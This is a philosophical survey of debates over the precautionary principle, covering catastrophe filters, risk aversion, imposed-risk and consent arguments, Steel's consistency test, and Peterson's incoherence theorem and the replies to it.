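Hopster (2021) resolves the conflict in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* by treating the probabilities as unclear rather than absent. If we have any evidence that an ice sheet might collapse, we can put some probability on it, perhaps a very wide range. The case calls for precaution because we have little confidence in that probability.

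Hopster then applies two tests in a fixed order. The threat must first reach a minimum level of plausibility, however severe the harm would be. If it does, the size of the harm determines how much more evidence is needed, with greater harms requiring less. The fear that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health fails the first test because it has no credible scientific basis. But if there are good grounds to think that reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could cause a catastrophe, limited evidence should be enough to hold such proposals back.

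There is no exact figure for the minimum, but Hopster lists questions that help to judge whether a threat reaches it:

- Do scientists understand a mechanism that could produce the harm?
- Do independent lines of evidence support it?
- How far do experts agree, and how good are their reasons?
- Has anything similar happened before?
- Is the system one in which surprises are likely?

Historical precedent can't be essential, since nobody would be left to record human extinction. A well-understood mechanism and independent evidence can make up for the lack of precedent.

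Weak evidence raises a further puzzle. Suppose a climate model gives an 18% chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but scientists think there is only an even chance that the model is sound. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 9%. The philosophers Carter and Peterson found this reduction perverse, because doubts about the model seem to call for more caution.

Hopster replies that the doubts matter in this way only if they make a worse outcome realistic. Once we have used all the evidence to settle on the worst realistic outcome, weaker support for that outcome makes it less credible. Hopster is right about the support the model gives. But the 9% leaves out the chance of a collapse if the model is wrong. If that chance were 30%, the overall probability would be half of 18% plus half of 30%, or 24%. Doubts about a model can therefore raise or lower the probability of a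 fixed outcome.

When the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, Hopster recommends planning for the upper end. If a catastrophe's probability could realistically lie anywhere between 0.001% and 10%, the decision-maker should treat 10% as the worst realistic case. To be consistent, she must do the same for any catastrophe that the precaution might cause.

### Aversion to risk instead of ignorance

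Gardiner's principle applies only when people don't know the probabilities. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this is the wrong basis for precaution. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she proposes an alternative in which people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds.

Her example is a choice between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer is worth 1, success as a musician is worth 10, and failure in either is worth 0. A cautious person might multiply the value of success by something smaller than its probability, such as the square of the probability.

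| | Chance of success | Expected value | Value to the cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Music school | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Music school is slightly better on the ordinary calculation, but law school is far better for the cautious person. She would choose music school only if success as a musician were worth more than 98. Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Climate policy affects future people, whose attitudes we don't know, so governments should accept high costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster.

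Costs still matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Unlimited emissions carry a 10% chance of disaster, worth 0, and otherwise lead to a world worth 10. Strict limits reduce the chance of disaster to 2%, but the world without disaster is then worth only 9. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected value, 9 against 8.82. If the probability of avoiding disaster is squared, the limits score higher, 8.64 against 8.1. But if the limits were so expensive that the world without disaster was worth only 8, their score would fall to 7.68, and the cautious choice would be unlimited emissions.

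In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak separates this attitude, *risk-avoidance*, from *ambiguity-aversion*, which means deciding pessimistically because one can't assign precise probabilities. If scientists established that the chance of a climate disaster was exactly 10%, an ambiguity-averse person would lose her reason for special caution, but a risk-avoidant person would keep hers. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. This seems right about many of them, since people who fear the collapse of civilisation mainly fear how bad it would be, and more precise odds would not comfort them.

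Buchak's approach also yields a recommendation when both options threaten a disaster, because it weighs all the outcomes. But it requires at least rough probabilities, and Gardiner wrote for people who don't have them. Using the upper ends of two very wide probability ranges would produce an answer, though it might depend on little more than which range was wider.

### When both options threaten a catastrophe

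In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) deny that restricting precaution to catastrophes settles even climate policy. They mainly criticise the philosopher Henry Shue, who adapted Rawls's conditions to a choice between ambitious and unambitious cuts in emissions. Shue argued that unambitious cuts risk the end of civilisation and that the costs of ambitious cuts are acceptable.

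Steigleder and colleagues reply that nobody knows in enough detail what a world energy system without carbon emissions would look like, or how to build it in time. It would have to power lorries, ships and aircraft as well as supply electricity. A government that cuts emissions fast may drive polluting factories abroad, or lose the next election to a party that would do nothing. They conclude that the remedies for climate change may carry serious and even catastrophic risks, so policymakers can't avoid weighing risks against each other.

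These are good reasons to doubt that the precaution has only minor drawbacks, but they don't show that it is as dangerous as unlimited warming. Lost elections and relocated factories would mainly make the policy fail, leaving the world with the original threat. A collapse of energy supplies that led to mass starvation would itself be a catastrophe, but the evidence for it would have to pass the same test of credibility as the evidence for extreme warming.

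Maximin can still rank two policies that each risk a credible catastrophe, provided people agree which catastrophe is worse. Clarke notes that they may disagree, for example if one policy risks extreme warming and the other extreme famine. The table shows how maximin and Gardiner's principle handle the possible cases.

| Worst credible outcomes | Maximin alone | Gardiner's principle |
|---|---|---|
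| Both options: acceptable losses of different sizes | Choose the smaller loss | Doesn't apply |
| One option: catastrophe. The other: an acceptable loss | Avoid the catastrophe | Avoid the catastrophe, if the probabilities are unreliable and there is little to gain |
| Both options: catastrophes, one clearly worse | Choose the lesser catastrophe | Doesn't apply, because the guaranteed minimum is unacceptable |
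| Both options: catastrophes that are equally bad or that nobody can rank | No answer | Doesn't apply |

If one option might end the human species and the other might kill a million people, maximin favours the second. Many people would agree if they knew nothing about the odds, but they might change their minds if extinction was barely credible and the million deaths were nearly certain. A catastrophe filter is clearest when one option carries a credible risk of catastrophe and the other carries no risk of anything comparably bad. Even then, someone who expects great benefits from the dangerous option can dispute how much it is reasonable to give up to avoid the catastrophe.

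## 2006 to 2023: giving priority to risks imposed on others

A catastrophe filter depends on how bad an outcome would be, whoever brings it about. Many defenders of precaution think it also matters who creates a risk and whether the people exposed to it have consented. They argue that the paralysis objection assumes what it should prove, because its second premise is that every option, including inaction, might *cause* serious harm. That is true of inaction only if failing to prevent a death counts as causing it, and many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them.

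Suppose a company wants to build a factory beside a town of 20,000 people. Its smoke would kill about two residents a year, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 for each. The factory would make a medicine that saves 20 people a year, all of them abroad. On Sunstein's reading, the strong principle forbids building the factory because two residents would die, and also forbids not building it because 20 patients would die. But if the principle covers only risks that people impose on others, it applies only to building the factory, because the patients would die of their disease and not from anything the company did. The default is therefore not to build, and the company must justify the smoke to the residents.

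This default applies equally to old and new sources of risk. The owners of a factory that has emitted smoke for 50 years owe their neighbours the same justification as the owners of a new one, so the argument doesn't support the exemptions that kept old American coal plants running.

It leaves open how much worse it is to impose a death than to fail to prevent one. If the government counts each death from the smoke as equal to *k* deaths from the disease, it should refuse the factory when 2*k* is more than 20, which means when *k* is above 10. Someone who thinks killing is only twice as bad as letting die would approve the factory, while an absolutist would refuse it however many patients it saved.

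### The community as an agent

The legal scholar Douglas Kysar defends the distinction for whole political communities. He argues in *It Might Have Been* (2006) that cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's effects on everyone's welfare and treats imposing a risk the same as forgoing a benefit. He thinks this leaves out the community that makes the decision.

Kysar's argument starts with individuals and borrows from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. Suppose someone tells you always to do whatever has the best consequences. If you ask why, the answer "because that has the best consequences" will convince you only if you already accept the rule. You need another reason, and to look for one you must see yourself as responsible for your actions in a way that you aren't responsible for everything else that happens. Kysar applies this to governments. Officials who tell an agency to follow cost-benefit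 analysis could have chosen another method, so the community has to answer for the choice.

Kysar compares the precautionary principle to the doctor's maxim "first, do no harm". No doctor follows it literally, since surgery always does some harm, but it reminds doctors that they are responsible for what they do to a patient. He also values the regret that comes with this sense of responsibility. A government that sees the two deaths in the town as a fair exchange for 20 lives has no further reason to think about them, but one that regrets them will keep looking for a cleaner process.

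Scheffler's point shows that a government needs a reason for maximising welfare, but it may well have one, such as that everybody's life matters equally. A government could accept full responsibility for its choices and still approve the factory, so the argument doesn't establish that imposing harm is worse than allowing it. Kysar admits that the principle doesn't specify when a community should relax its precautions, and says that none of the principle's serious supporters would ignore forgone benefits altogether.

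He is more persuasive when he points out that cost-benefit analysis also has a baseline, because it takes existing economic arrangements and preferences as given. For example, if analysts measure the harm from the smoke by what residents would pay to avoid it, the same smoke counts as less harmful in a poor town than in a rich one.

Kysar developed these ideas in his book *Regulating from Nowhere* (2010). The title refers to the detached standpoint that policymakers are meant to adopt in cost-benefit analysis. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's summary of the book, this standpoint fails to engage them ethically with the hardest environmental problems. *The Challenge of Regulating Objectively*, a review in The New Atlantis, calls his critique sound but treats many of his complaints as objections to how people use cost-benefit analysis, not to the method itself.

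### Acts and omissions by governments

Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule deny that the distinction suits governments. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), they argue that if executions deter enough murders, a state that refuses to execute murderers shares responsibility for the murders that executions would have prevented. They say a government always has some policy, whether it permits something or forbids it. By the same reasoning, a government that refuses the factory has chosen a policy under which 20 patients die.

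Governments differ from private people in ways that support this view. An individual who had to prevent every preventable harm would have no life of her own, but a government has no private life to protect. It can also spread costs through taxes and gather information about distant effects. Kysar grants all this and accepts that governments have wide duties to prevent suffering. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a White House official said the hurricane was responsible, not the president, an excuse Kysar rejects. But he argues that even a powerful state faces forces it can't control, such as the weather and other countries, so it still makes sense to distinguish what the state does from what merely happens.

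That shows the distinction is intelligible for governments, but not how much it should count. A better answer to Sunstein and Vermeule concerns what the company owes the residents. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, describes a view on which people owe each other the basic conditions of a decent and independent life, and argues that physical safety is a strong candidate for one of those conditions. On this view, the company would wrong the residents by endangering them for the sake of strangers, and the government steps in to enforce what the company owes. Similarly, a police officer who stops a thief from robbing one man to buy medicine for another enforces the first man's right to his money, and we can recognize that right without deciding whether the officer has "acted" or "omitted".

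This answer works only when a private party creates the risk. When the state creates it, for instance by building a dam above a village, defenders of the answer need a claim about governments after all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen John (2007) makes such a claim. He holds that a government's duty not to harm its population overrides its weaker duty to do good.

A regulator that bans a medicine also acts on people, since it uses the force of law to stop a willing seller and a willing patient. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns does more than fail to help. But the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a rescuer hurrying to save five people from the tide, who can reach them only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Stopping this rescuer seems right to most people. Refusing to permit the factory resembles stopping Foot's driver, because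 both the factory and the rescue would endanger third parties. Banning a drug whose side effects fall only on the patients who choose to take it is closer to holding back the lifeguard.

### Making the risk-creator show safety

Sachs defends a strong version of the precautionary principle, which turns this priority into a legal rule by placing the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. His practical reason is that firms will study the dangers of their products if they can't sell them otherwise. His moral reason is that people who market something hazardous have obligations to those it might hurt.

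Sachs calls the result a "stop and think" mechanism. In the example, the company would have to tell the regulator how poisonous the smoke is, how far it spreads and how likely an accident is, which the residents could hardly find out for themselves. The default could be a warning or a restriction on use instead of a ban. For the most hazardous classes of chemicals, Sachs proposes "regulatory offramps", which let a manufacturer keep selling a chemical for limited purposes if it can show that those uses are safe. He wouldn't apply the rule everywhere. Where a risk affects only a few people, he thinks lawsuits and informed consent are often enough.

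Sachs's best-known model is drug licensing, but it is an awkward example of an imposed risk because the patients who bear a medicine's side effects can refuse to take it. Licensing still protects their consent, since they can't knowingly accept a danger that nobody has studied. That is a good reason to make companies test their drugs and publish the results, but a much weaker reason to refuse an untested drug to a dying patient who understands that the evidence is incomplete. The moral case for Sachs's rule is stronger for factory smoke, which the residents downwind can't refuse.

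### Why a right against all risk fails

One precise version of the imposed-risk view is that nobody may expose others to a risk of serious harm without their consent. Petrenko and McArthur defended something close to this in 2011. They argued that you may play Russian roulette with your own head if you think it worthwhile, but never with the head of someone who hasn't agreed, however small the chance of death and however much anyone would gain.

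Nearly everything people do exposes others to some risk. Driving to work might kill a pedestrian, and so might the lorry that delivers a filter to the factory. A right against all such risks would forbid building the factory, fitting the filter and sending out the demolition crew, so the paralysis returns. Limiting the right to risks above some probability avoids this, but it permits small risks to any number of people, however many deaths result. If the limit is one in a million, a company can impose a one-in-ten-million risk of death on each of 300 million people without violating anyone's right, and about 30 of them can be expected to die.

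In the encyclopedia article *Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2020) argues that theories based on rights have a deeper gap, because they have to assume that being exposed to a risk is equivalent to being harmed, when that is what they should explain. If the smoke drifts over a resident who never falls ill, it isn't obvious what she has lost.

### Exchanges of risk

Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. He rejects the usual answer, that the total benefits exceed the total risks, because it lets one person's gain offset another's danger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that adding up risks and benefits this way ignores who bears the costs and whether they chose the risk.

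Hansson's alternative allows people to exchange risks to their mutual benefit. When you and I drive, we each endanger the other a little, but we both gain from being able to drive. In a 2003 article he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

The rule changes the verdict on the factory if the residents can use the medicine. Suppose the disease would kill 5 in every 10,000 residents each year without the medicine.

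| Change in a resident's yearly risk of death, per 10,000 | Medicine all exported | Medicine also sold in the town |
|---|---|---|
| From the smoke | +1 | +1 |
| From the disease | 0 | −5 |
| Net change | +1 | −4 |

If the company exports all the medicine, each resident is worse off and has a complaint, but if the town has access to it, each resident is safer with the factory than without it. The residents still haven't consented in the second case, but the company can justify the factory to each of them in terms of her own interests.

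A resident with asthma, however, might face a higher than average risk from the smoke, say 10 in 10,000, which would leave her 5 worse off. If every activity had to benefit every person, she could veto the factory, and someone could probably veto almost anything. Hansson therefore refers to a whole *system* of risk-taking, because the resident may gain more from other people's risky activities than she loses from this one. But the wider the system, the easier it is to abuse. An official could tell any badly polluted town that it benefits from industry in general, and only the requirement of fairness guards against this.

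A company can also create the mutual benefit deliberately. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) argues that those who would otherwise lose from a risky activity can demand protective standards and a share of the benefits. The company might have to fit filters, pay for a clinic and supply the town with cheap medicine. Where both the risks and the benefits are very uncertain, Kysar recommends environmental assurance bonds in *Ecologic*. The company deposits money before it starts and loses some or all of it if damage occurs. This gives it a reason to be careful even if nobody knows the odds, but the money cannot compensate people who die.

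### The price of precaution

Munthe treats these trade-offs as central. There is a moral objection to imposing a risk without showing that it is acceptable, but precaution is also open to objection, because every protective measure brings costs and risks of its own. A sound principle has to determine how much sacrifice precaution justifies, so it must allow for degrees of precaution. Munthe therefore rejects the philosopher Hans Jonas's absolute ban on risking human extinction, which, like the catastrophe principle, would forbid every option.

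Munthe also doubts that individual rights can do the balancing. A thousand small chimneys might together make a city's air dangerous. Closing one would deprive its owner of a livelihood and would not noticeably improve anybody's health. Closing all of them would save many lives, but nobody could match a particular owner's loss to a particular person saved. Munthe concludes that precaution is a public good, for which the community as a whole is responsible. The fact that an act exposes someone to a risk is still a reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh that one.

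Munthe has defended giving harms more weight than benefits of the same size. Most people see a difference between an even chance of winning or losing a modest sum and an even chance of doubling or losing everything they own. This extra weight alone wouldn't protect the residents, because the patients' deaths are harms too. The weight applies to both groups unless the government also distinguishes imposing a death from failing to prevent one.

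### Consent as a political standard

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, agree with Petrenko and McArthur that imposing a risk without consent is morally wrong. They extend this even to playing roulette with a water pistol. But they note that governments permit road traffic for the sake of faster and cheaper transport, even though it kills people who never agreed to the danger. If precaution were a moral duty that only another moral duty could override, all such policies would be immoral. They conclude that the precautionary principle is a *political* principle for reconciling a community's wish to avoid unconsented risks with its other goals. A country facing famine may therefore reasonably accept farming methods that a rich country would refuse.

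Hansson's account of traffic seems better, because it explains why some traffic is acceptable and some isn't. Drivers who endanger each other all gain from being allowed to drive. A child who lives beside a motorway that her family never uses has a stronger complaint, which could easily be overlooked in a general appeal to the community's goals.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar offer a checklist, which they want each community to debate and adapt. Precaution against a technology is justified if:

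- the technology would bring some benefit
- science gives a plausible account of how it could cause a certain harm
- the harm is significant
- there is no morally acceptable situation in which the potential victims would knowingly consent to the risk
- the benefit would not make up for the harm if it happened.

The government must then use a practicable alternative that imposes no unconsented risk, if there is one. Otherwise it must require measures to avoid or reduce the harm. It bans the technology only if neither is possible, and reconsiders when new evidence arrives. The consent condition also covers future generations. Nobody can ask them, but the condition requires only a judgement about which risks they could conceivably accept.

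Under the checklist, the government would first look for filters and other sites, which is sensible. If there are none, it may have to ban the factory. But the checklist can probably produce contradictory instructions, although Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar say it can't. Suppose the smoke might, at worst, kill 50 residents a year instead of two, and refusing the factory might, at worst, lead to the deaths of 100 patients instead of 20. The checklist can then be used to rule out the factory, since saving 20 patients wouldn't make up for 50 deaths in the town. It can also be used to rule out the ban, since saving two residents wouldn't make up for the deaths of 100 patients, who never consented either.

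As a safeguard, they require anyone who uses the checklist against a precaution to admit first that the precaution does some good. This is awkward for people who deny climate change, but the patients can readily admit that clean air is good for the town. To block the patients' argument, the government would have to say that the disease, not the ban, kills them. The checklist therefore still depends on the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

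### When the baseline is strong

The case for making those who create a risk justify it is strongest when they can be identified, and when the people exposed to it haven't consented and get none of the benefit.

| Case | Identifiable imposer | Exposed people who haven't consented | Their share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that exports all its medicine | The company | The residents | None |
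| British nuclear waste in the Irish Sea | The plants and the government that licensed them | People in Ireland | Little or none |
| Road traffic | Millions of drivers | Some, including children | Usually large |
| New medicine with side effects | The company | None, if patients know the risks | Large |

In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order measures against two British plants that were to release nuclear waste into the sea between the countries. Britain replied that Ireland hadn't shown even reasonable grounds for concern, and most of the judges agreed that there was too little proof of serious harm. One judge objected that the tribunal had given Britain the benefit of the doubt, and another wrote that a state must prove its activity harmless. On the imposed-risk view, these two judges were right that Britain should have to justify the risk, because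 Irish people had no vote on the plants and little to gain from them, though proof of complete harmlessness is too much to ask.

Each missing condition weakens the baseline differently. Without an identifiable imposer, nobody can carry the burden of proof, and the government has to set rules for everyone. If the people exposed have agreed to the risk, the regulator mainly has to make sure they know the facts. If they share in the benefit, the imposer can cite it as a justification, and the question becomes whether the exchange is fair. Consent is hardest to obtain when a risk falls on everybody, as people fear with advanced AI.

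Even when all three conditions hold, the baseline can't pick out an option if the alternative also imposes a serious risk. When a government chooses between reactors and coal, the neighbours of both kinds of plant can demand a justification, so the government still has to compare the two risks.

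## 2006 to 2021: attempts to make precaution consistent without a baseline

In a choice between reactors and coal, the baselines described so far either favor one side from the outset or fail to distinguish between the two. Between 2013 and 2015, Steel tried to do without a baseline. He proposed applying the same test to a precaution as to the danger that prompted it.

Steel keeps Manson's three parts, which he calls the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the recommended precaution, but he treats all three as adjustable. Filling them in produces a *version* of the principle. One version is "if an activity might possibly lead to irreversible harm, ban it". Another is "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to irreversible harm, replace it with an alternative where feasible". Two tests then limit what a version can justify:

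- *Consistency*: the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass the first test, the less costly one is better.

The use of antibiotics before surgery shows what the first test adds. Doctors often give them to prevent infection. In 2006 Per Sandin argued that infection is the danger that matters here, so the risk of breeding resistant bacteria doesn't make the principle forbid the antibiotics as well. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore resistance when deciding how doctors should use antibiotics. Under his test, a hospital must ask whether resistance is serious enough, and the evidence for it good enough, to trigger the same version of the principle that recommended the antibiotics.

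Steel thinks climate policy passes the consistency test. He counts warming as a possible catastrophe because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would reduce the world's output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and he sees little reason to expect this to cause an economic catastrophe. A version of the precautionary principle that restricts activities that could plausibly lead to catastrophe therefore recommends the tax and doesn't also recommend against it.

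### A nuclear ban at two settings

Suppose a country wants to close its reactors and would burn more coal instead. Steel's procedure, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, starts with a safety target, and missing that target counts as the harm. The regulator then picks the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a consistent version of the principle.

Suppose the first target is that no source of power kills more than 1,000 people in any year. If a plausible mechanism is enough evidence, the version recommends closing the reactors, because a meltdown might kill that many. It also recommends against closing them, because smoke from the extra coal might too, so the ban fails the consistency test. The ban still fails under a stricter knowledge condition, because there is better evidence that coal smoke kills than that a meltdown would kill so many. If the regulator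 counts only deaths in ordinary years, the version supports replacing coal with reactors.

If the second target is that no accident at a power station forces 100,000 people from their homes, the ban now passes. Reactor accidents have displaced that many people, and no accident at a coal-fired station plausibly could.

| Safety target | Evidence required | Do reactors trigger the version? | Does more coal? | Result |
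|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 deaths in any year | Plausible mechanism | Yes | Yes | The ban is inconsistent |
| At most 1,000 deaths in any year | Deaths in ordinary years | No | Yes | Replace coal with reactors |
| No accident that displaces 100,000 people | Plausible mechanism | Yes | No | Ban reactors |

Once the harm condition is fixed, a precaution can pass only if the evidence that it causes harm is weaker than the evidence for the harm it prevents. The regulator can then set the knowledge condition between those two levels of evidence.

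The test is useful because a government has to name the replacement to apply it. *The Five Parameters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, argues against nuclear power on precautionary grounds, partly because people 100,000 years from now might come across the waste without knowing what it is. But the argument applies only "provided that there are alternatives". Closing reactors and building wind farms might pass the test at a setting where closing them and burning coal fails. If stricter safety rules for the reactors would also meet the target and cost less than the wind farms, the efficiency test favours the rules.

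### Where the baseline went

Steel's method applies the same conditions to the reactors and the ban, so neither is the default option. But its harm condition is a harm filter, and in the example the choice of filter decides the result. Requiring the regulator to use the least demanding workable knowledge condition removes some of the regulator's freedom but leaves the safety target open. The choice of target therefore takes the place of the baseline.

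Two reviewers of Steel's book made related complaints. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, points out that there are "innumerable ways" to set the conditions so that the resulting precautions pass both tests. These precautions may differ radically in cost, and Munthe thinks only an ethical argument can decide between them. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, concludes that applying the proposal requires value judgments.

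Manson, who also reviewed Steel, asks what makes something an economic catastrophe and how to compare it with a health catastrophe. The question does not arise in Steel's climate example, because it pairs a clear catastrophe with an outcome that hardly anyone would call catastrophic.

Steel does offer a reason for preferring some settings. Governments have acted too late in many cases, such as asbestos, and he argues that they have seldom rushed into harmful environmental regulation. That record supports acting on fairly weak evidence when the alternative is to wait. It is less helpful with reactors and coal, because restricting either one protects the environment from some harm.

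Moving the baseline is still an improvement, because a government that openly states its safety target and applies it to its own precautions gives critics something definite to challenge.

### When no version works

If the harms on both sides are equally bad and equally well supported, every version of the principle applies to both options or neither. The same may be true of an AI halt if there are credible catastrophes on both sides. In such cases the principle cannot justify either precaution. Steel's own example is pre-emptive war. If no version can consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle can't justify it.

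In the power example, Steel's principle would support neither a ban on reactors nor a ban on coal, so the government would need another rule, such as comparing the expected deaths. Without one, it will probably keep its existing power stations, but the principle gives it no reason to.

Steel says his consistency test eliminates versions of the precautionary principle that ban everything. Munthe thinks this is a mistake, because the test rejects precautions, not versions of the principle. A version that bans everything is therefore not eliminated, although it never justifies anything. Munthe would add a separate requirement that an acceptable version not systematically ban every option.

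### Paralysis and incoherence

Writers on precaution use "incoherent" for two different defects. *Precautions & nature*, an essay on regulation, calls the strongest forms of the principle incoherent because they lead to paralysis. In decision theory, a rule is incoherent if it conflicts with other conditions that rational choices should meet.

A rule can be paralysing without ranking options inconsistently, and the reverse is also possible. A paralysing rule forbids every option but doesn't rank them, so it can't rank them inconsistently. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea can choose between any two of the drinks, so she isn't paralysed, but her preferences are circular. Steel's consistency test addresses paralysis and wasn't designed to detect circular preferences.

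### Peterson's theorem

In 2006 Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent in this second sense. He assumed that a decision-maker can rank outcomes by likelihood without having exact probabilities. He called outcomes bad enough to trigger the principle "fatal". In the table, *F*(X) is the likelihood that option X has a fatal outcome, X ≻ Y means X is better than Y, and X ∼ Y means they are equally good. These symbols are a simplified version of Peterson's.

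| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | If Y is sufficiently more likely than X to have a fatal outcome, X is better, provided the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely | If *F*(Y) is sufficiently greater than *F*(X), then X ≻ Y |
| Archimedes | Some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for worse prospects otherwise | For some X and Y with *F*(Y) > *F*(X), X ∼ Y |
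| Dominance | An option that does at least as well in every circumstance *s* is not worse | If Y(*s*) is at least as good as X(*s*) for every *s*, then not X ≻ Y |
| Total order | Any two options are comparable, and preferences don't go in circles | X ≻ Y, Y ≻ X or X ∼ Y; if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z |

Peterson proved that no rule can satisfy all four. The conflict is between the first two, as Boyer-Kassem (2017) shows in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* with an example adapted from Steel. The example uses probabilities to make the conflict easier to see, and a result of −10 counts as fatal.

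| Result | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 (fatal) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option Y | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Option X | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% | 0 |

X has a smaller chance than Y of both the best result and the fatal one. Someone who thinks these differences cancel out regards the two options as equally good, as the Archimedes condition allows. But if a fall from 25% to 15% in the chance of the fatal result is "sufficient", the precautionary condition makes X better than Y, which contradicts their being equally good.

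Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, later showed that the contradiction doesn't require dominance or a total order. Precaution requires that when Y is sufficiently more likely than X to be fatal, only X is acceptable. A single such pair in which Y is still acceptable, perhaps because it offers much more otherwise, contradicts this requirement.

Peterson also considered a cruder condition, under which two options are equally good whenever they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two options each have a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would probably kill a thousand people under the first and a billion under the second. Under this condition they are equally good, which conflicts with the idea that making a worse outcome less likely is an improvement. Defenders of precaution can easily drop the condition, since precaution doesn't require ignoring the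 size of a catastrophe.

Peterson concluded that precaution should guide what regulators believe rather than how they choose. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he wanted regulators to prefer false positives and consider the views of all the experts.

### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Thomas Boyer-Kassem, who also wrote the 2019 review of Steel, notes that Peterson showed that the principle conflicts with other conditions, not that it contradicts itself, so a defender can reject one of those conditions instead. Boyer-Kassem makes three objections.

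He first argues that Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when there is no such list. For example, nobody had thought of ozone loss when CFCs came into use. This objection narrows the theorem's scope but doesn't refute it. Steel, for one, intends his principle to cover cases where people know the outcomes and can compare their likelihoods.

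His second objection is to the Archimedes condition. People who distinguish fatal outcomes from others often think that no ordinary benefit can make up for a fatal one, so they will reject the condition from the start. The theorem therefore doesn't show that their view is inconsistent. Steel instead rejects the condition because, if a regulator has only rough labels such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", any claim that a particular increase in danger exactly cancels a benefit is arbitrary.

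Stefánsson and Stewart both answer Steel by removing the word "exactly", so their results require only that a benefit can sometimes at least make up for an increase in danger. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem also doubted that Peterson could extend the theorem to outcomes whose values nobody can compare. Stewart's version covers these outcomes, because an option can be acceptable without being comparable to the alternative.

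A defender can still consistently deny that any benefit ever justifies a noticeable increase in the risk of catastrophe, but this position is very demanding. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) gives the example of AI research, which most people support for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnosis, even though it plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely.

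Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's precautionary condition depends only on each option's most likely fatal outcome. In an example with invented probabilities, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant has two plans. Under the first, each of eight devices has a 4% chance of exploding and killing the team, and at most one can explode. Under the second, a single fault has a 10% chance of killing them. The first plan is preferable under Peterson's condition because 4% is less than 10%, even though its total risk is 32%.

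This is a good objection to the condition as a general rule. Stefánsson replies that one can treat the eight explosions as a single possibility, and that the condition only has to hold in simple cases where each option has one fatal outcome. If the full principle implies the condition in those cases, a contradiction there is enough to create a problem for the principle.

### Excusing small risks

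Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-offs and want to ignore trivial dangers. Stefánsson examines two ways of doing this and finds that each conflicts with a plausible condition.

The first is to excuse small *increases* in risk. Suppose a regulator allows any increase below one percentage point if the benefit is large enough, but forbids larger increases whatever the benefit.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Yearly benefit |
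|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | none |
| B | 1.6% | $100 billion |
| C | 2.2% | $200 billion |

If $100 billion is enough to make up for 0.6 points of added risk, B is better than A and C is better than B. But C is 1.2 points riskier than A, so A is better than C. These preferences violate *transitivity*, which requires that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A. The regulator can choose between any two options, but each of the three is worse than one of the others, so the incoherence leads to paralysis when all three are available.

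The regulator could break the circle by measuring every increase from A, which would allow B and forbid C. But that would make A the baseline, and a country that started from B could move to C.

The second way is to excuse small *resulting* risks. Suppose the regulator accepts any option whose total chance of catastrophe is at most 1%, provided its benefits are good enough. Farmers want to replace an old weedkiller and an old insecticide with better ones, and the chemicals don't interact.

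| | Old chemical | New chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Weedkiller | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Insecticide | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Each new chemical on its own has a risk below 1% and is better than the old one. But the combined risk is above 1% for the new pair and below 1% for the old pair, so the regulator must prefer the old pair. This violates what Stefánsson calls *sub-alternative dominance*, the principle that if one plan is at least as good as another in each of its parts, and the parts don't affect each other, it should be at least as good overall.

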